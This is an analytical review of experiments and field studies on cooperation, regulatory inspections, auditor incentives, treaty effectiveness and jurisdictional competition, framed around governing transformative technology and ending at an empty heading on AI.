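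A binding vote can restrain free riders. *Cooperating with the future* (2014), by Oliver Hauser and colleagues, presents a game in which five players share a pool of 100 units and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next five players; otherwise, the next group gets nothing. Players gain nothing by holding back. When they decided individually, a greedy minority almost always destroyed the pool. When each player voted on an amount and everyone received the median, the groups consistently preserved it.

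The median rule works because it needs only three of the five players to be moderate. If each player has a 70% chance of being moderate, all five will be moderate only about 17% of the time, but at least three will be about 84% of the time. The vote also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. But the vote failed when it did not bind everyone, so the result supports national laws more than treaties, which countries can refuse to join.

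Punishment can also sustain cooperation when it falls on the right person. In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, contributions to a shared pot fell over time when players could not punish each other. When players in fixed groups could pay to fine one another, contributions rose close to the maximum.

Fining whole teams worked much less well in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (Milinski and Marotzke, 2022). Milinski and Marotzke put 396 students into groups of nine, gave each group a target of €180, and split most of the groups into three teams of three. In one version, a team could vote to fine another team. Each fine cost the members of the team imposing it €0.50 each and the members of the fined team €2 each. Teams did this about nine times per game, but contributions were no higher than in groups without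 fines. Milinski and Marotzke explain that the fines also hit players who had paid their fair share, and these players then paid less. Trade sanctions against a country have a similar drawback, since they hurt people who had no part in its decision.

The paper's title refers to another version, in which each team had its own target of €60 and received a cash bonus for approaching it. These groups paid significantly more than undivided groups of nine and on average exceeded the €180 target. This is weak support for Ostrom's case for many small centres of decision, because this version added both team targets and a bonus. The bonus was also large. It rose from €4 to €8 per player when a team's total went from €58 to €60, so a player who paid the last €2 got €4 back. The bonus alone may explain part of the increase in contributions.

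### The representatives people elect

Governments negotiate on behalf of voters, who may judge a negotiator by how little their own country has to give up. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studied this with 630 students. In 15 groups of 18, the students formed six "countries" of three, each with a representative who decided how much of the country's combined €120 to contribute. Other students played in groups of six or 18 without representatives. Every group played three games with a 90% chance of loss, and the countries could replace their representatives after the first and second games.

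A computer chose the first representatives at random, so they should have been no more selfish than anyone else. Even so, they contributed less than players in groups of six who decided only for themselves, and 33% of their groups reached the target, compared with 60% of the groups of six. Acting for others who were watching seems to have made people tougher negotiators.

After the first game, the representatives whom voters kept had contributed significantly less than those they voted out. After the second game, that difference was no longer significant, but candidates who promised to pay less than their share were more likely to win. Voters mostly chose candidates like themselves. Those who had written selfish pledges gave 71% of their votes to selfish candidates, and those who had written fair pledges gave 79% to fair candidates. Winners also tended to keep their promises, so elections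 worked well for each country's voters, though often at the expense of the other countries.

The groups still improved with practice, because fair representatives made up for what selfish ones did not pay. Suppose one player in a group of six pays only €10. The others can bring the total to €120 by paying €22 each, which leaves each of them with €18. If they refuse, they will probably lose everything. Milinski and colleagues call the selfish player's strategy extortion, and argue that it helps prevent disaster because it makes fair players contribute more.

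That argument holds only while enough fair players remain. In one ordinary group of six, five players paid €80 between them. The sixth could have saved the group only by giving up all €40 they had, but paid €22, and the group missed its target. Across all groups in the study, the success rate rose from 40% in the first game to 67% in the third, partly because players could lose everything in one game and start the next with fresh money. Nobody could do that after a real catastrophe.

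### A race between two companies

In the games so far, players share a danger but don't race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race in which the danger is private. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which advanced them one step, and an Unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 points rather than 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe.

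The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But the winner, or each tied player, might suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, and a player's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of their moves that had been Unsafe. A player who lost the race faced no setback and kept the points from each round.

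The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | One Unsafe move against a Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always race do slightly better than two who never do, so there is little reason for restraint. At 60% and 90%, players do far better if both stay safe. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who never makes one, and it carries only a ninth of the maximum risk, so the temptation to get slightly ahead is almost as strong at 90% as at 10%.

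Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each person's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players often chose Unsafe at every level of risk, including the 10% condition that the researchers added later, and there was no significant difference between 60% and 90%. The small downside of a single Unsafe move may help explain why.

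They then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who had just moved safely in a level race, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (the statistical model's coefficient was 0.607, and e^0.607 ≈ 1.8). That would raise a 50% chance of an Unsafe reply to about 65%. Players who opened with an Unsafe move also tended to make more Unsafe moves later.

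The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of that player making an Unsafe move by about a third. This effect was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded the player's opening move. When the player had instead just moved unsafely against a Safe rival, the estimates imply that trailing made another Unsafe move slightly less likely.

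Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these patterns are associations. A rival's last move reflects both players' earlier moves, so the data can't show that it caused the reply. Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. The researchers' model, in which strategies spread as people imitate successful players, reproduced the broad pattern across the three risk levels. But they got the best fit by assuming that people respond only weakly to differences in payoff, so the fit does little to explain why the participants chose as they did.

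Two players who copy each other's last move will stay safe if both begin safely, but one early Unsafe move can set off a long exchange of Unsafe moves. If companies behave the same way, a rule that keeps the first moves safe could do more good than one introduced after the race has begun, though the experiment did not test any such rule.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race with seven AI language models as players and found no common strategy among them. Models that recalled the rules well often lost track of the state of the race, and rewording the game could change the models' moves. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human participants in this kind of research.

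### From volunteers to governments

Success rates can vary widely even between groups of ordinary people. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues ran the €120 game with 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. Some groups played with the same payoffs and 90% chance of loss as the students of 2008. Every group reached the target, and most paid more than they needed to in early rounds. Visitors who volunteer for an experiment at a fair may be unusually cooperative, and their contributions went towards planting trees nearby. If a change of setting can raise success from half of groups to all of them, we can't use either figure to predict how often governments will succeed.

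In other groups at the fair, players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. These groups succeeded too, but the poorest players gave up about 71% of their money and the richest about 47%. A group can avoid a disaster while dividing the cost in a way that its poorer members might refuse to accept again.

The effects of changing a rule are more dependable than the success rates, especially when several research teams have found them. Uncertainty about a threshold reduced cooperation in most experiments that tested it, among both students and online adults, although Hurlstone and colleagues found only a slight effect when the threshold was low. Communication helped in China and among volunteers from many countries. In this section, the evidence on elections and on fining whole teams comes from one study each, with 10 to 15 groups per condition.

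Small payments are a weakness, but it is hard to tell which way they bias the results. Students might be more careful if they could lose more than €20, but higher stakes would also make it more tempting to let others pay. Governments and companies have advisers, contracts and years to negotiate, while most of these players were anonymous strangers who met for a single session. But the players knew the rules, the exact probability of loss and what everyone else had done, which is more than any developer of a new technology knows about the danger or its rivals.

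None of these games combines a race for a large prize with a disaster that would hurt everyone, which is the situation that worries people most about transformative technology. The closest is the game between rival companies, where an Unsafe winner risks only its own earnings. If its players also bore part of the loss from a rival's setback, they would have a reason to want the rival to be careful, and experimenters could test whether they became more careful themselves.

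## Field and statistical studies of regulators and treaties

Outside the laboratory, economists can study real inspectors, banks and factories, but they seldom control who gets which treatment. Safety inspectors tend to go where accidents have happened, so the workplaces they visit have more injuries than others. Injuries there usually fall afterwards even if the inspector achieves nothing, because an ordinary year tends to follow a bad one. The best studies of regulators avoid this problem by using lotteries, fixed rotations or sudden departures, which have little to do with how a firm behaves.

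### Workplace safety inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not picked. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make recorded injuries rise even when a workplace is becoming safer.

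In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs, and that the improvement lasted at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible effects on employment ranged from a 0.5% loss to a 5.8% gain, which is fairly reassuring. The plausible effects on sales ranged from an 8.4% loss to an 8.8% gain, so the study can't rule out a sizeable loss of sales.

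The study fell short of the clinical trial to which Levine likened it. The researchers didn't know which firms had entered the lottery and lost, so they chose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms picked in the lottery. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as only "moderate".

The same three researchers later studied a true lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran among 13,251 of the country's more hazardous workplaces. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports that being picked for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

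The 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it picked and also inspected 24% of the others within the next three years. Dividing 3% by the difference between those shares gives about 5%. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used a different method and five years of data on the same programme, and estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries. Inspections therefore probably work, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. Even at the foundation's lower estimate of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, and about $3,400 per inspection, preventing an injury costs the public about $4,250, excluding whatever employers spent on becoming safer.

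However, OSHA can visit less than 1% of the about 8 million workplaces it is responsible for, even with help from state agencies, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). If injuries were spread evenly, a 9% reduction at 1% of workplaces would lower the national total by less than 0.1%. The threat of a visit may also make other firms more careful, but none of these studies measured that. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could prevent up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where a visit would help most, but this requires years of injury records, which a regulator of a new technology wouldn't have.

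### Bank examiners and lobbyists

Two regulators can apply the same rule very differently. Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining them on a schedule fixed by law. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits under federal supervision, perhaps because tougher examiners made them admit losses.

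Bank failures were more common where state supervisors were more lenient. The rotation between state and federal examiners gives strong evidence that federal examiners are tougher, but much weaker evidence that leniency caused the failures, because a depressed local economy could both cause banks to fail and make officials reluctant to be strict with them.

One possible explanation, following Stigler's theory, is that state officials serve the banks they supervise. In an earlier version of their paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) reported that capture could explain some of the differences between states, but in the published version they found no support for self-interest, including the hope of a later job at a bank. State supervisors instead seemed to give more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, to have different resources. This change of conclusion supports Carpenter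 and Moss's warning against diagnosing capture too readily. But it offers little reassurance about reliability, because a supervisor who spares a weak bank to protect local jobs may be honest and still let the danger grow.

The four researchers also had some stake in the result. Two of them worked at Federal Reserve banks, part of the federal side of the comparison, when the association of state bank supervisors sent them formal comments on the working paper (CSBS 2012).

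There is better evidence that personal connections matter in Congress. A former Senate aide who becomes a lobbyist can sell knowledge of how government works or access to a former employer, and only the access disappears when the senator leaves office. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that such lobbyists lost 24% of their revenue when their senator left. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior. The 2010 version of the paper, quoted in Mother Jones' *Senate Gold Mine* (2010), put the loss at about $177,000 a year for a lobbyist with median revenue. Earlier trends did not explain the drop, which also appeared in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, according to the passage in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

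Clients evidently pay for access, but the study doesn't show that access changed any vote. The other three quarters of the lobbyists' revenue may reflect expertise, which legislators need when they write rules for a complicated industry.

American law tries to limit the danger by requiring lobbyists to register. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that lobbying firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when former congressional officials joined them without registering. The data don't show what work these officials did, but the public register probably omits some people who are paid for their political connections.

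### When companies choose their own auditors

A regulator that can't inspect everyone often relies on private auditors, who usually depend for their next contract on the companies they audit. The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, but the state built in safeguards: an auditor must requalify every two years, may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose its licence for false reports.

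These safeguards didn't work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

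| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineering colleges measured again in 20% of cases |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |
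| False reports that pollution was within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, as Hume would have expected of rules designed for knaves.

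Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. These plants had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If a plant still chose its auditor, a few rechecks would give the auditor only a weak incentive to be accurate, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. With higher fees but no rechecks, auditors could pocket the extra money, or plants could bribe them. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

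The trial is still a serious warning about any scheme in which a company picks and pays its own auditor. Gujarat had professional standards, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a licence, but 29% of ordinary audits falsely reported that pollution was within the limit. The industry could still fund audits through a levy paid into a common fund, as long as no company decided which auditor the fund paid, or how much. Someone who could not win the company's business would have to recheck part of the work, and a regulator would have to act on the results.

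This would be harder with a new technology, for two reasons. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. If five companies dominate an industry, an auditor assigned to one of them at random will soon meet it again, and may hope for a job or consulting work there. The colleges in Gujarat could also repeat the auditors' measurements in the same places with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. Two teams testing for an unfamiliar danger might honestly disagree, and a bonus for matching the second team's result could lead auditors to report whatever they expect others to find.

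Such a reform would also be hard to get adopted. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any market, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. When the United States tightened its accounting rules in 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of auditors, a milder change than Gujarat's, but it did not become law.

### Pooling the evidence on treaties

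Researchers can't assign treaties to countries at random, so most studies compare members with non-members, or the years before a treaty with the years after it. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) brought together the quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. A member of the team says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies. Only 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to pool.

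Pooling requires a common scale, and there is no natural one for child labour, trade and pollution. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, explain that the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which for a simple estimate is

Z = estimated effect / standard error.

The standard error measures the uncertainty of the estimate, and a Z-statistic above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose one treaty cut child labour by 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5, and another cut emissions by 10% with a standard error of 5%. The first has a Z-statistic of 4 and the second of 2, but this doesn't mean the first did twice as much good. The Z-statistic measures how clearly researchers can detect an effect, which depends partly on how much data they have. Trade economists often have records from thousands of pairs of countries, so trade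 treaties may look more successful partly because they are easier to study.

On this scale, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team detected no overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, which included financial penalties and expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such benefit. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better, which fits Barrett's view that broad agreements tend to be shallow.

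The team had planned the comparisons by field and by enforcement in a published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it is less likely that they noticed the patterns by chance and explained them afterwards. The theory of self-enforcing agreements also gives a reason to believe the result for trade. A country can raise its tariffs against a partner that cheats and keep trading freely with everyone else, but it can't take clean air or safety away from one free rider.

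The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties have either failed or "been insufficiently studied", and a pooled estimate near zero is consistent with either. The 53 treaties are also a tiny and unusual selection from more than 250,000, although that total probably includes many bilateral ones. Researchers study treaties whose aims they can measure, in fields where many countries have kept records for years. They are less likely to study a treaty that prevented a war, because it would leave little data.

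It is harder still to know what would have happened without a treaty. Suppose 60 of 100 countries would behave well anyway, and 50 of those 60 sign a treaty that nobody else signs. All the members behave well, compared with 20% of the non-members, even though the treaty has changed nothing. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins accept that this selection problem is real but argue that a treaty can both attract well-behaved countries and improve their conduct.

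Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the review, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them. But nearly every country has joined the convention, so there are almost no non-members to compare with its members.

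The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, because countries choose whether to accept penalties. They may accept them most readily in treaties they already mean to keep. If so, adding penalties to another treaty would achieve less than the averages suggest. The review also found larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification, when a treaty becomes binding. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiation itself may change how governments behave, but it could equally mean that governments sign once they have already decided to change.

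One way to reduce these problems is to use the trend before a treaty to forecast what would have happened without it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* does this for cigarette consumption. It separates the question of whether measures such as tobacco taxes reduce smoking from the question of whether the treaty caused governments to adopt more of them. A treaty that recommends effective policies can still have no effect if governments would have adopted them anyway.

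Arms control is the field closest to the control of a dangerous technology, but it offers few cases for statistical study. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so one or two decisions can change an estimate a great deal. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu adjusted for which kinds of country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still concluded that it had made members less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Their result is a reason not to judge arms control by the review's average for security treaties.

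Some later writers have treated the review's finding as settled. For example, *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites it as a reason to doubt treaties without enforcement, but doesn't test the finding. The review is stronger evidence that a treaty can fail even if many countries sign it than that treaties of a particular kind must fail.

### From averages to rare disasters

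Researchers could measure the effect of safety inspections because injuries are common. When the harm is a rare catastrophe, a clean record over a decade is weak evidence that the rules work. Suppose each of ten companies has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a good regulator would halve that chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 37% without the regulator (0.99^100) and 61% with it (0.995^100). Someone who began with even odds that the regulator worked would, after ten safe years, think it about 62% likely.

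The rate of common accidents can also be a poor guide to the risk of rare ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later concluded that the company had wrongly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. Inspections that reduce falls and cuts by 9% may therefore do nothing about faults that could destroy a plant.

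Even a large average improvement may not be enough when one failure is irreversible. If audits were independent and each had the 29% chance of a false pass found in Gujarat, the chance of no false passes in ten audits would be about 3%. At the reformed rate of 6%, it would be about 54%. The reform is a great success for a river, because each honest report can reduce pollution a little, but if the audits covered ten products that could each cause a catastrophe, there would still be about a 46% chance that at least one dangerous product had passed.

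Governments watch extreme hazards more closely than ordinary ones. American nuclear power stations have government inspectors permanently on site, so OSHA's 1% coverage is a poor guide to how a regulator would treat a technology it believed could kill millions.

The findings about incentives probably apply to transformative technology better than the percentages do. Auditors who depend on a client for work have the same reason to please it whether the client makes dye or something far more dangerous. A regulator can also check for such problems before any disaster, by sending a second team to repeat some of an auditor's tests or by having two examiners judge the same product separately. Disagreements and near misses are far more common than catastrophes, so even a few years of these checks could reveal a weak regulator in time to fix it.

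## Competition between jurisdictions over rules

An inspector can make a plant safer only if the plant stays in the inspector's jurisdiction. A company that can move to another state or country can choose which rules it follows, and governments that want its jobs and taxes may compete to offer rules it prefers.

### How competition loosens or tightens rules

Suppose two neighbouring states both require factories to filter their smoke. Each state's factories are worth 50 to it in wages and taxes, and unfiltered smoke would do 30 in damage to any state that allowed it. If one state drops the rule, its neighbour's factories move in, so it gains 20 (50 − 30) and the neighbour loses 50. The neighbour can win its factories back by dropping the rule too, which leaves it 30 worse off than at the start instead of 50. Both states then have the same number of factories as before, but with unfiltered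 smoke. This is a race to the bottom, and Swire (1996) analyses it as a prisoner's dilemma in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*.

The race starts only because the factories are worth more to a state than the damage they do there. If the damage were 60, each state would keep its rule whatever the other did. But if the wind carried half of that damage across the border, each state would count only the 30 that stayed at home, and each would drop its rule and end up 60 worse off.

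Looser rules are sometimes better. If pollution filters cost each state's factories 40 and prevent damage worth only 30, both states gain when neither requires them. The legal scholar Richard Revesz argued in 1992 that competition between states often has these benefits, and that if states could not compete over pollution rules, they would compete over something else, such as taxes.

Competition can also make rules stricter, mainly when a rule applies to all products sold in a place, regardless of where they were made. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in 1995, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Anu Bradford, a law professor, later described a "Brussels effect", in which companies around the world follow the European Union's rules.

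The effect depends on the cost of making two versions of a product. Suppose a carmaker sells 200,000 cars a year in a strict market and 800,000 elsewhere, and a second production line would cost $100 million a year. If a cleaner car costs $100 more to build, selling it everywhere adds $80 million to the cost of the cars sold elsewhere, so the company makes only the cleaner car. If it costs $200 more, the added cost is $160 million, so the company makes both. But if the strict market bought 600,000 of the million cars, the added cost would fall to $80 million, and the company would again make only the cleaner car.

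Companies that already meet a strict rule may want their own government to impose it on their competitors. Vogel found that German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for American buyers, supported stricter European limits. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* cites similar work on ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard that spreads to countries from their main export markets.

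When the EU required a common charging socket on phones, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide. But when the EU required Apple to allow rival app stores, the company at first allowed them only in the EU, because software can differ between countries at little cost.

### Company law and Delaware

An American company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. More than two thirds of the 500 largest companies have chosen Delaware, where about 0.3% of Americans live. Taxes and fees from incorporation provide roughly a quarter of the state's general revenue, so its legislators have good reason to keep companies happy.

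William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders. He wanted national minimum standards. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose state let managers cheat them, which would make it harder for the company to raise money. Competition should therefore lead states towards laws that investors like.

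Roberta Romano tested the two views in 1985 and found that share prices tended to rise when companies announced a move to another state, usually Delaware. This supports Winter, though companies often move when planning something else investors welcome, such as an acquisition. Robert Daines reported in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian then found that the advantage had disappeared after 1996 and had never applied to large companies.

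Lucian Bebchuk took a middle position, arguing that competition serves shareholders on most questions but protects managers on the ones managers care about most, such as hostile takeovers. Recent events fit his view. Tesla reincorporated in Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, and in 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling owner.

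Even if Romano and Winter are right, their argument would not extend to dangerous products. Investors who dislike a company's rules can pay less for its shares, but strangers endangered by its products have no similar way to put pressure on the company.

### Corporate tax

The race between jurisdictions is clearer in tax rates. According to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, the world's average corporate tax rate fell from 40.18% in 1980 to 23.58% in 2025. The average had levelled off in the years before 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates international tax rules, covers a different group of countries. Their average rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues rise as global corporate tax rates continue to stabilise* (2025), and stayed at about 21.2% from 2020 to 2026, according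 to its *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026).

In low-income countries, revenue from corporate tax rose from 0.8% of GDP in 2000 to 3.1% in 2023, even as tax rates fell. The Tax Foundation explains that governments generally made up for lower rates by reducing tax reliefs. Looking only at headline rates therefore exaggerates tax competition between countries, although revenue might have grown even more without that competition.

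In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies with revenue above €750 million. Suppose such a company books €100 million of profit on an island that doesn't tax it. The parent company's home country can collect the missing €15 million. If it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The island's zero rate no longer saves the company anything, so the island might as well collect the €15 million itself. By 2025, six of the 15 jurisdictions without a corporate tax, including Bermuda and the Bahamas, had introduced a 15% top-up tax, as had nine of the 18 countries with rates below 15%. The agreement avoids the weakness of Barrett's treaties, in which a country gains by staying out.

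The agreement proved weaker against a large country. The United States withdrew in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on countries that might tax American companies' profits under the new rules. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* reports that the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed in June to exempt American companies from the rules that let foreign governments tax profits earned elsewhere. Congress dropped the retaliatory tax, and the wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

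American companies still owe the top-up taxes that Bermuda and other jurisdictions charge on profits booked there. A haven that repealed its top-up tax could again offer them a lower rate, although the United States itself taxes some of their foreign profits. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* raises the possibility that foreign companies will move their parent company to the United States to gain the exemption. Governments also still compete through tax credits that the agreement allows. In the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, the tax campaigner Zorka Milin says the January deal "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. By September 2026, several other countries had moved forward with the tax.

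### Pollution

In *Environmental Protection & the States*, Graham (1998) recalls that fear of a race to the bottom was a powerful argument for America's national environmental laws of the early 1970s. Statistical evidence is needed to determine whether polluters actually move to places with looser rules, known as pollution havens.

Some companies do move production to places with looser rules. The Clean Air Act imposed stricter rules on American counties with dirty air. Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that these counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, compared with cleaner counties. Many of the jobs may have gone to those cleaner counties, so the national loss was probably smaller. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found in 2008 that imports from Mexico and Canada grew most in the industries whose pollution costs had risen most. But Levinson calculated in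 2009 that pollution from American factories had fallen by about 60% in 30 years while output rose by 70%. Most of the fall in pollution came from cleaner technology, and moving dirty production abroad played at most a minor part.

Governments may loosen their rules to keep firms from leaving, even when firms can move less easily than governments fear. If they do, a state that is stricter than its competitors should relax, while one that is already laxer should have no reason to respond. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in how American states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States responded to the states they competed with for investment, but not in the one-sided way the theory predicts.

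Konisky and Woods's later study, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of enforcement of air pollution and surface mining rules and did find the lopsided pattern. The two studies cover different periods and only partly overlapping rules, and either difference may explain the reversal. Coal seams cannot move, but mining companies can choose where to dig next. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents.

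Federal environmental law sets minimum standards that states may exceed, which should limit a race to the bottom. Many states have responded by forbidding their own agencies to exceed those standards. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped spread these laws. A national minimum can therefore also become the most that many states require.

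### Banks that chose their supervisors

Before the 2008 financial crisis, an American lender could change its supervisor by changing its charter, the licence under which it operated. One such supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, depended on fees from the lenders it supervised. Washington Mutual, the largest of them, provided 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. Countrywide, a leading mortgage lender, switched to the office in 2007.

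Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets, collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Senate investigators found that examiners at its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had recorded hundreds of serious problems at the bank, but their superiors had done little about them. The office also supervised AIG, the insurance group that the government rescued the same month.

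Citigroup and Wachovia, which had different supervisors, also needed rescuing, so choice of supervisor cannot explain the whole crisis. Nor is it clear whether the Office of Thrift Supervision was lenient because it feared losing banks to other supervisors or because its leaders believed in light regulation. But the incentive to be lenient was clear enough that Congress abolished the office in 2010 and restricted troubled banks from switching charters. When state and federal examiners alternate at the same bank, as in the study of examiners' ratings, the bank at least cannot avoid the stricter one.

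### What decides the direction

The cases suggest that a jurisdiction is more likely to loosen its rules when the regulated activity can move elsewhere cheaply, when the rules apply where a company produces or registers, when the jurisdiction's market is small, and when most of the harm falls on people outside it.

| Field | How easily companies can escape | Where the rule applies | Who bears the harm | Result |
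|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company law | Easily, by a vote and paperwork | Where the company incorporates | Shareholders in every state | Disputed |
| Corporate tax before the minimum | Easily, by booking profits elsewhere | Where the company reports profits | Other countries' treasuries | Rates fell, then levelled off |
| Factory pollution | Slowly and expensively | Where the factory stands | Mostly neighbours, some downwind | Modest pressure to loosen |
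| Bank supervision before 2008 | Fairly easily, by changing charter | Where the bank holds its charter | Borrowers, investors and taxpayers nationwide | Leniency in some of the worst failures |
| Car exhaust | Only by giving up the customers | Where the company sells the car | Mostly residents of the market | Rules tightened |

These conditions are inferred from a few cases, remain untested, and can conflict with one another. Market size can also work against a rule. The EU can use its large market to spread strict standards, while the United States used its economic weight to exempt its own companies from the minimum tax.

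### Where AI fits

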